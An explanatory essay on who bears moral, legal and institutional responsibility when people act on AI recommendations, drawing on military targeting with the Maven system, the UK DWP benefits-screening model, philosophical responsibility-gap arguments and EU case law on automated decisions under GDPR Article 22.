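# Who is responsible when an AI recommendation is treated as a tool's output and not as a decision

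## How AI recommendations enter military and institutional decisions

An AI recommendation is software output that proposes or ranks actions, which a person or another organisation then adopts or rejects. Armies use such recommendations to choose targets, and public agencies use them to look for fraud or error in benefit claims. These organisations usually call the software a tool that only advises. On that description, the person who approves the output made the decision and is the natural one to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Whether that person is in fact responsible can depend on whether the question is about blame, criminal guilt or who pays.

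A decision-support system is software that analyses data and advises a person but does not carry out the action itself. Such systems have existed for decades, but the volume of their output is new. The US military's Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform from the data company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Each strike also involves fewer staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, compare a 20-person army team using Maven with the 2,000 people who did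 similar targeting work in 2003.

### From prediction to execution

Several steps separate the data from the outcome, so "the AI decided" and "a human decided" are both imprecise. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish four of these steps in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A prediction estimates a fact or an event, for instance that a claim is probably fraudulent. A recommendation proposes what to do about it. A decision adopts or rejects the proposal, and execution carries out the decision. In their lending example, a model that scores an applicant has different legal implications and risks from a software agent that declines the application and writes the refusal to the file.

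A British benefits check has all four steps. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record, describes the software that screens the requests. The prediction is the model's estimate of the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests then go to an employee, and this referral is a recommendation to check the request, not to refuse it. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request, and DWP pays or withholds the money.

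DWP's second step is unusual because the employee does not see the risk score or learn that a model made the referral, and the department mixes in requests from a control group. The first two steps still affect claimants even when the employee approves the request, which then takes a day longer at the median than one that goes through automatically. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that non-UK nationals were more likely than UK nationals to be referred, but no more likely to be refused after a referral. A larger share of their requests therefore ended in a check that found nothing, although no caseworker chose this pattern.

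DWP also uses the human decision to measure the model, counting a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment. This is less circular than it sounds, because an employee who has not seen the score cannot simply be copying it. An office that showed its staff the score could not make this argument.

In Maven the steps are closer together. As CSIS describes it, computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike. A user compares them on time, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike, which a military unit carries out. According to Klare, commanders can also have the system generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance, so it may recommend targets as well as the assets to strike them. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has said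 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

The order to strike is only one part of the military decision. Defense One (2026) reports the journalist Shashank Joshi's account of the process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff assemble a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of off-limits buildings, such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write the orders. Software output can enter at several of these points. By the time a user chooses between two aircraft on a screen, other people have decided most of what matters about the strike, and some of them relied on recommendations too.

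Darapaneni and colleagues ask a different question about each step. For a prediction, they ask whether it is accurate and fair, which is the responsibility of the model's owner. For a recommendation, they ask what it is based on, such as whether it relies on an attribute that the organisation is not allowed to use. For a decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgement or acted by reflex, and whether that person could actually have overridden it. For execution, they ask about authority and whether anyone can undo the result. This scheme is their own and not settled doctrine, and courts do not always separate the steps.

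### The people in the chain

Five roles recur. The developer makes the system, the data supplier provides the data it runs on, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the approver is the person who accepts a given recommendation. The affected person bears the consequences, which can include death.

One body can hold several of these roles. DWP lists no outside party in its record, so it is both developer and deployer, and much of the data comes from the claimant's own application. Maven involves many more parties. Palantir integrates the platform, a US intelligence agency has produced computer-vision models for it, and Anthropic supplied its language model. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Any source can introduce an error. As of spring 2026, an outdated map was the most likely explanation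 for the American strike on a school in Minab.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, rather than systems that make recommendations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, reviews these weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

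Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare what happens when each kind of system makes the same mistake, such as taking a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. A decision-support system leads to harm indirectly, because someone must first believe its output and then act on it. An autonomous weapon carries out all four steps by itself, applying decisions that people made in advance about types of target. A decision-support system stops at the recommendation, or earlier if it only describes or predicts. The ICRC makes the same distinction and does not consider a weapon autonomous if a human decides, even when software feeds it information.

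The line between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon depends on how people use a system as much as on how engineers built it. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to question whether a fixed division into two categories is much help. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) considers a drone that alerts its operators to interesting objects, which is plainly not an autonomous weapon, and then one that also proposes a plan of attack, leaving the human only to say yes or no. If the operator routinely says yes, Blanchard and Bruun argue, the decision-support system has effectively become an autonomous weapon.

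Having a person approve an AI recommendation does not make it easier to say who is responsible for the result. For an autonomous weapon, the central question is whether the person who activated it could foresee and control its effects, while for decision support it is how far someone may rely on advice whose basis may be hard to reconstruct. Holland Michel thinks that dividing responsibility for a decision made jointly by a human and a machine may sometimes be harder than assigning responsibility for an autonomous weapon's effects.

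### Three ways of being answerable

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings. People are morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. They are accountable when they must explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences. They are liable when the law requires them to pay compensation or bear a penalty. People often confuse the three because the same person is often responsible in all these senses, but each can occur without the others.

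An engineer may notice that her company's model misreads the records of one group of claimants, keep quiet and leave before the first wrongful refusal. She deserves blame, but if no regulator or court can reach her, she is neither accountable nor liable. The new head of an agency can be accountable without being to blame or liable. If a parliamentary committee summons her over an error from before her time, she has to explain it and may lose her post, though she did nothing wrong and owes nobody money. Liability without blame or accountability is common in commerce. A supplier that has promised by contract to cover any loss from its software must pay even for a fault that no one could have foreseen, and once it has paid, it may not have to explain the fault.

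Accountability can also fail because a record is missing. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in American airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024. Weeks after the strikes, a senior US official said proudly that AI had helped identify the targets. Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Someone may well be morally responsible for al-Rawi's death, but an organisation that cannot say what its software contributed cannot give a full account of the death.

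Better accuracy would not solve the problem of accountability. Holland Michel points out that a military that rarely harms civilians by mistake can still fail to hold anyone to account when it does. The two kinds of failure he distinguishes are holding the wrong person in the chain accountable and holding the right person accountable too lightly. There may also be a responsibility gap, the philosophers' term for cases where blame or liability seems called for but no one meets the conditions for bearing it.

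### The tool claim and its two readings

Organisations that use decision support tend to describe it in nearly the same words. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a DWP spokesperson as saying of the benefits model, "Real people always make the final call." Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that American commanders have distinguished between AI "supporting" the chain of steps that leads to a strike and AI "controlling" it. Each is a version of the tool claim, the statement that a system only produced output and that a human made the decision.

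On one reading, calling an AI system a tool keeps a human answerable. A machine cannot stand trial or feel blame, so it would make a convenient scapegoat for a commander. The ICRC likewise insists that the law binds the humans who use a system, not the system itself, and that those humans remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. The claim may also be factually true. The campaign group Foxglove pressed the DWP for three years about how it scores claimants for fraud risk. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, Foxglove concluded that a caseworker reviews every case without seeing the score, and that it could not prove the algorithm decides anything.

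The claim can also be read as moving blame away from those who shaped the result. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose software proposes freezing customers' accounts, with one employee reviewing some 300 proposals a day. That leaves just over a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. They argue that the lender remains accountable even when the employee approves a proposal, and that a string of quick approvals is evidence of badly designed oversight. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind such software and the person who reviews its proposals. Klare reports a similar concern about military use, quoting Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality".

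Much of the disagreement comes from treating the tool claim as one claim when it is two: that a human made the decision, and that this human is therefore responsible for it, perhaps solely. Foxglove's findings support the first claim for DWP but have no bearing on the second. The ICRC's position requires that some human be answerable, which could include the commander who set the pace as well as the officer who gave the order. So the two readings can both be right about the same system. Which matters more in a given case depends on what the approver could have known and done, and on whether anyone looks further up the chain once the approver has been identified. Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, calls in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* for rules that would stop AI systems from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. It also wants states to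 make their use of such systems traceable, because otherwise outsiders can hardly check even whether a human made the decision.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office buys a system from a contractor to find people who no longer qualify for their payments. Each month the system recommends stopping 1,000 payments. It is right in 900 cases, but in the other 100 the person is still entitled to the money. An officer must approve each stop before it takes effect and, unlike the DWP employee, she sees the recommendation. The office is hypothetical, but Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the US states that have invested in AI to flag possible problems in food-assistance cases.

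Even a conscientious officer can find the 100 wrong cases only by examining all 1,000, because nothing marks them out. If she has only the information the system used, she is more likely than the system to be wrong when she overrules it. She is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what it does not flag. If she approved everything unread, she would be right nine times in ten and finish her caseload early, but 100 people a month would lose money the office owes them. Under the tool claim, those 100 wrong decisions are hers, although the contractor's work produced the error rate and the office set her caseload.

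## The argument that nobody is responsible

A well-known philosophical argument leads to a very different result from the tool claim, that a machine's work can end in harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the argument about machines that learn, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons three years later. It has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
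2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The people who use the machine cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot bear blame.

If all four premises are true, no one is left to blame. Neither author wrote mainly about machines that advise, and the premise about users has to change when a person must approve the output first.

### Why makers and users lose control

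Matthias bases the link between control and responsibility on how people already think about machines. An operating manual describes how a device will behave, which passes control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. You are at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither party has enough control. A technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, with a 20-minute delay, may lose it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society treats that as an accident and shares the cost.

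Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. A programmer writes every instruction in an ordinary program and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its developers can only test how it behaves. Some systems also keep learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Supervision does not help when the machine has more information than its operator or works too fast to follow. Matthias did not think society could give up such machines, so he wanted moral and legal ways of dealing with the gap.

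His point about makers is weaker for the many current systems that stay fixed between updates. Makers can test a fixed system on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it. They still cannot predict what it will do with each new case, but they can find out how often it goes wrong and for which groups of people.

Matthias also sets aside, as "a different point", that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type at all if the manual did not warn buyers properly. His argument is therefore about the single bad outcome, and it leaves open who is responsible for putting a machine with a known error rate to work. The same is true of another of his examples, software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks they chose correctly and so deserve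 no blame for a false alarm. That may be right, but the designers still chose which mistakes patients would suffer, and they would clearly have been at fault if they had chosen badly.

### A war crime without a criminal

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be put on trial when an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

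The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the buyers took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow rejects this once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then take the blame for choices she did not control. The remaining candidate is the machine, but on Sparrow's account punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that other people can take seriously, and no machine in existence or in development could suffer in this way. In *From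 coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later tried to avoid questions about machine minds by proposing criteria for purely legal responsibility, but this would not give the victims anyone to blame.

Sparrow draws a stricter conclusion than Matthias did in 2004. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, because this is the least respect owed to the enemy. He concludes that armies ought not to use weapons if nobody can answer for the deaths they cause. Simply assigning the blame to the commanding officer would be unjust to that officer.

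The argument depends largely on how much autonomy the machine has. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, and sometimes kills people nobody meant to kill, it may be similar enough to artillery that the officer remains responsible. A system that misreads benefit records is much more like artillery than like an aircraft with its own reasons for killing prisoners.

### When the system only advises

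If a system only gives advice, the premise about users is false as stated. Unlike the lift operator, the officer in the invented benefits office has control over each outcome.

Both philosophers anticipated this reply. In a footnote, Matthias calls it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses it because the machine was meant for places without experts, and because nobody would need a machine if an expert were always available. In practice, however, DWP and the American military have people to check the output and still use the software, to choose cases for attention or to work faster. Sparrow takes human approval more seriously and agrees that it would avoid his dilemma for some time. But he adds that a version of the problem returns when the human relies on the machine's information. He describes a fighter pilot whose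 display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, the mistake occurs before the pilot decides to fire.

A better premise for advisory systems is that the approver could have refused, but had no grounds for refusing this recommendation rather than any other. She has control but lacks knowledge. Suppose the benefits officer refuses 100 of the 1,000 recommendations at random. On average, she will prevent ten wrongful stops and continue 90 payments that should have ended. She will also approve the other 90 wrongful stops, because she cannot tell which ones they are.

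The new premise covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because it is fully true only when nobody could have arranged a better basis for the decision. It does not apply if the officer could have telephoned the claimant or opened a file that the system had not used, because then she was careless. If the office gave her no time to do either, she has an excuse, but that does not excuse the people who set her workload.

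Knowing that one recommendation in ten is wrong can also make someone responsible. Matthias discounts such knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against error in a given case, but responsibility does not require a guarantee. Someone who drives a car whose brakes fail one time in ten is to blame for the crash, even though they cannot predict which time it will be. An office that stops payments on such a system's recommendation is in a similar position if it knows the error rate and could have checked the claims first. The officer's share of the blame depends on what she knew and whether she could object.

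### An adviser who is usually right for reasons no one can follow

The officer's system is right nine times in ten, and its mistakes are at least of a familiar kind. The argument is harder to resist when an adviser outperforms the experts in the cases where they would overrule it. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, takes his model from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the experts watching. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and later commentators thought the move had won the game.

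Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military decision-support systems to show it too. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry, perhaps because it estimates that few enemy foot soldiers are nearby, and the commander may be unable to see that estimate. If she follows the advice and her soldiers die, Simpson thinks she is not to blame, provided she used the system as instructed. The plan contradicts the principles by which she would normally judge it, so she can rely only on the system's general reliability. Establishing that reliability was mainly the job of the people who developed, bought and authorised the system, so most of the responsibility moves to them.

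He extends this to recommendations that surprise nobody, and adds that the commander also loses her claim to praise. If her military knows that the system does better than she does, she has a duty to comply. A patient who wants to understand a machine's treatment plan may turn it down because she bears the risk herself, but a commander who turned down a recommendation for that reason would be risking other people's lives.

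A system's speed, like its brilliance, can make it unfair to blame the operator. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must engage 1,000 targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot, but blaming him for a mistake would be exploitative, because he had no time to judge anything and the military would escape blame by shifting it to him.

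Simpson thinks some person or institution is always responsible, even when nobody deserves blame. If the authorities kept the risk to civilians as low as the technology allowed, and the expected military benefit justified that risk, a civilian's death may be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame.

The argument is convincing about tactics, but it excuses less than Simpson suggests. A record of reliability is evidence only about situations like those in which the system earned it, and Simpson points out that training cannot reproduce a real enemy and that enemies adapt. He leaves the commander little to do beyond confirming that the system suits the situation, but in a changing war that could be the hardest part of her job. She can also check whether a plan is lawful without understanding why it would succeed. For example, people can find out whether a building on a target list is a school.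 Go requires no such check, because every legal move is acceptable and capturing a stone kills no one.

For some kinds of advice, there can hardly be a track record. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, consider AI systems that advise governments on whether to go to war. If a state strikes first because software classified an adversary's troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can establish afterwards whether the adversary would have attacked. The officials who authorise such a system cannot vouch for its reliability in the way Simpson's argument requires, so a leader who follows its advice cannot pass much of the responsibility to them.

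### Four gaps and the problem of many hands

The argument so far has been that nobody can be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this a culpability gap, in which something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They also describe three other responsibility gaps.

In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to give her patient the reasons for the diagnosis, and the benefits officer may only be able to tell a claimant that the system recommended stopping the benefits. This can happen even when the recommendation is correct and nobody deserves blame.

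Software can also create a gap in officials' public accountability by moving discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work outsiders seldom see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors to American states could not or would not explain the failures of their welfare software.

An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the law but have not been trained to resist pressure to use a new weapon unlawfully. The tool claim could widen this gap, because an engineer who keeps hearing that a human makes the decision has less reason to think of the system's errors as her concern.

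All four differ from the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. In that problem, so many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. It can arise without software. For example, 20 clerks passing paper files to one another can wrongly stop a pension without any of them having done much. An engineer who trains a neural network alone and acts on its advice has no colleagues to blame, but may still be unable to foresee its mistake. An inquiry can in principle work out what each clerk did, but it could establish every fact about the engineer's case and still find nobody who should have known better.

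In practice the two problems occur together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that agencies now exchange and reuse so much data that a citizen who finds an error may not know where to complain. Müller and colleagues point to the "integrators", the project managers, engineers and lawyers who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Public debate concentrates on developers and users and tends to overlook integrators. When people say that nobody is responsible for an AI system's mistake, they often mean that nobody has yet worked out who did what. This uncertainty doesn't excuse anyone and is a reason to investigate.

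### Whether there is a gap at all

Several philosophers reject the argument. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise that commanders have no control over autonomous weapons. He argues that being in command can itself make a person responsible for what happens, even if someone or something else carries out the order. His reasoning applies even more easily to a person who can veto each recommendation. But it addresses only her control, and she still lacks knowledge when the recommendation is opaque.

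Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with those who would halt AI because of the gap and with those who hope to bridge it. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technologies. This is a promising answer to the accountability gaps, since people can learn to demand explanations in new ways. It is less satisfying on culpability, because a new practice of blaming officers would not make any of them guilty. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the trouble comes from how people think about responsibility, not from technology, and that the dispute is about whether the practice of holding people responsible is metaphysically prior to the fact of their being responsible. Society can close a gap by changing the practice if someone is responsible only because a sound social practice treats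 her so, but not if the practice has to track some earlier fact about her.

Kiener (2025) argues instead that there is an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the harm an AI system causes. The difficulty is then how to deal with so many of them. On this view, the benefits officer may well be responsible for a wrongful stop, along with the contractor and the office that employs her.

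Others accept that there are gaps but doubt that they matter. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when exactly these gaps are supposed to occur and why anyone should worry about them. Simpson, in earlier work with Vincent Müller, pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and that society tolerates this if the risk is low enough and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is in dispute. Their reply is good for now, but it will weaken wherever regulators and courts settle on standards.

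In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology. He notes that the navy relieves a captain of command if her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep, because she is responsible for building a crew that can act well without her. Filler thinks that a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it is no better than one who orders fire on an unverified report. He fears that AI will become a "moral car wash", in which leaders come to see violence as something the technology authorised and not as their own act.

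Simpson would excuse a commander who follows a reliable adviser that she cannot understand. Filler disagrees, and holds that no one may use a system in a setting where people cannot reliably understand its behaviour. They agree that the people who authorise the system are responsible for it.

Filler is persuasive about caseloads, missing explanations and hurried purchases, all of which somebody chose. Even Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. But the sleeping captain illustrates accountability more than blame, since the navy need not show that she caused the collision. Filler also concedes that it can be wrong to refuse an AI system that would spare civilians. An institution may therefore have to choose between a predictable method that kills more people and a less predictable one that kills fewer. If it chooses the second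 with care and someone dies, the gap is "deliberate" only in the sense that people knowingly took a justified risk, which is very close to Simpson's tragedy without a culprit.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody meets the ordinary conditions for blame, perhaps someone could agree to take responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose an exchange in which the holder of a prestigious office agrees beforehand to be responsible for what a machine does. The agreement is enough to make that person responsible, without any other causal link to the harm. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal, the "moral gambit", in which those who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility for its unpredictable effects as well as its intended ones, knowing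 that they may lose this gamble. Taddeo and Blanchard restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons and combine it with audits and procedures for redress.

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) doubts that armies would honour the gambit. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody. Commanders in the US system largely decide whether to pursue such cases, and they have little reason to do so when an inquiry might examine their own conduct. If armies did enforce the gambit, Chomanski expects that officers would refuse to use a system even when it could save lives. He compares them to officials at the US drug regulator, where a team in the early 1980s was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed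 that the evidence was compelling but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that a man who promises to take the blame for his brother's crimes does not become guilty of them. He can take on a duty to explain, apologise or pay, so an agreement in advance can make someone accountable and perhaps liable. It can make them culpable only if accepting the risk was itself reckless.

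Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* relies less on one person's willingness. Proxy responsibility means taking responsibility for the decisions of another actor, human or artificial, that cannot bear it. For decisions about going to war, Sienknecht proposes building an AI oversight body into the process so that individuals can take on that role. An expert body within the process could also supply some of the knowledge that an isolated approver lacks.

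Treating the recommendation as a tool's output puts the benefits officer in much the same position as these volunteers, but she did not agree to be responsible for the contractor's error rate, and she gets no prestige for it. If the office wants someone to accept responsibility in advance, the better candidate is whoever could have declined to buy the system or given her fewer cases.

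## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Legislators often need to settle whether the officer or the software decided on a wrongful stop, though philosophers can discuss who is to blame without settling this. Many rules on automated systems, such as duties to notify people or explain an outcome, apply only to a "decision", and some apply only if no human took part in it. An organisation that describes its software as a mere adviser is therefore making a legal argument as well as a moral one, because it may escape those duties if the description is right.

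The legal tests are hardest to apply when an approver nearly always agrees with the system. Suppose the officer in the invented benefits office accepts 98% of the system's 1,000 monthly recommendations and refuses 20. The system is wrong about 100 people, so even if all 20 refusals are correct, 80 people wrongly lose their payments. But the acceptance rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 98% if the system were wrong about only 20 people.

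### A credit score that was already a decision

The most thorough court ruling on this question is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA gives lenders scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to repay. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the others did.

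A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also claimed, in effect, that its score was a tool's output, saying that it only sent information to its clients, who made the actual decisions about contracts.

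The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The dispute was about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. People subject to these decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

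The Wiesbaden court saw that OQ might be unable to get this information from anyone. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court saw this as a gap in legal protection and asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be the decision.

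The Court of Justice read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so it met the second condition. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score with a "determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision.

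The Court applied the word "solely" to the score, and used the bank's behaviour only to show how much the score mattered. It therefore did not have to determine whether someone at the bank had considered the application properly, although most arguments about human review concern that last step. The Court reasoned that treating the score as merely preparatory would let companies circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

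One company's prediction and another's refusal can both be decisions in law, each with its own duties. SCHUFA may therefore still have to answer for its score even if a person at the bank made the final decision. The Court did not ban credit scoring, because Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind in principle but allows exceptions. It left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

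Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, think regulators have read too much into the case. The two lawyers note that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. In their experience, credit agencies typically instruct lenders by contract not to decide on the score alone, so they call the Court's premise questionable. They are right about the limit of the ruling, but a contract clause is weak evidence of what lenders do. A better objection is that SCHUFA's duties now depend on how its clients use the score. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

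If the benefits office were in the EU, its contractor would be in much the same position as SCHUFA, because a recommendation to stop a payment almost always leads the office to stop it. The officer's 98% agreement rate would be strong but not conclusive evidence against the contractor. If she examined every file independently and agreed because the file supported the recommendation, it would be hard to say that the recommendation had determined the result.

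The reasoning is harder to apply if the office built the software itself, because the Court was worried about a gap between separate organisations. The argument would then be about the quality of the officer's review. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection regulators warned that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what the reviewers were qualified to do.

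### What the affected person can find out

SCHUFA made it clearer who owes an explanation. *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the ruling did not settle how much the explanation must contain. The Court addressed that question in 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator turned a customer away because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low.

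An Austrian court had ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least justify withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked what the company had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice answered that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

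Under this ruling, a benefits claimant might learn that the system would not have recommended stopping her benefits if its data had included her latest payslip, which the officer may not know. But the right to an explanation is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22. If the officer's review takes the case outside that article, the claimant loses her clearest claim to an explanation, even though the recommendation and the result are the same.

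### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed on the same three grounds. It also wanted to let companies call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

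Member states have changed their position on amending Article 22 more than once. *The Digital Omnibus*, an assessment by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the first compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, dropped the change. By May 2026 a milder amendment had returned. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that this draft kept the "right not to be subject" wording, on which the Court had based its prohibition in principle, and moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, regrets the move to a recital because it leaves more to the regulators.

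EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects in February. Until the new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

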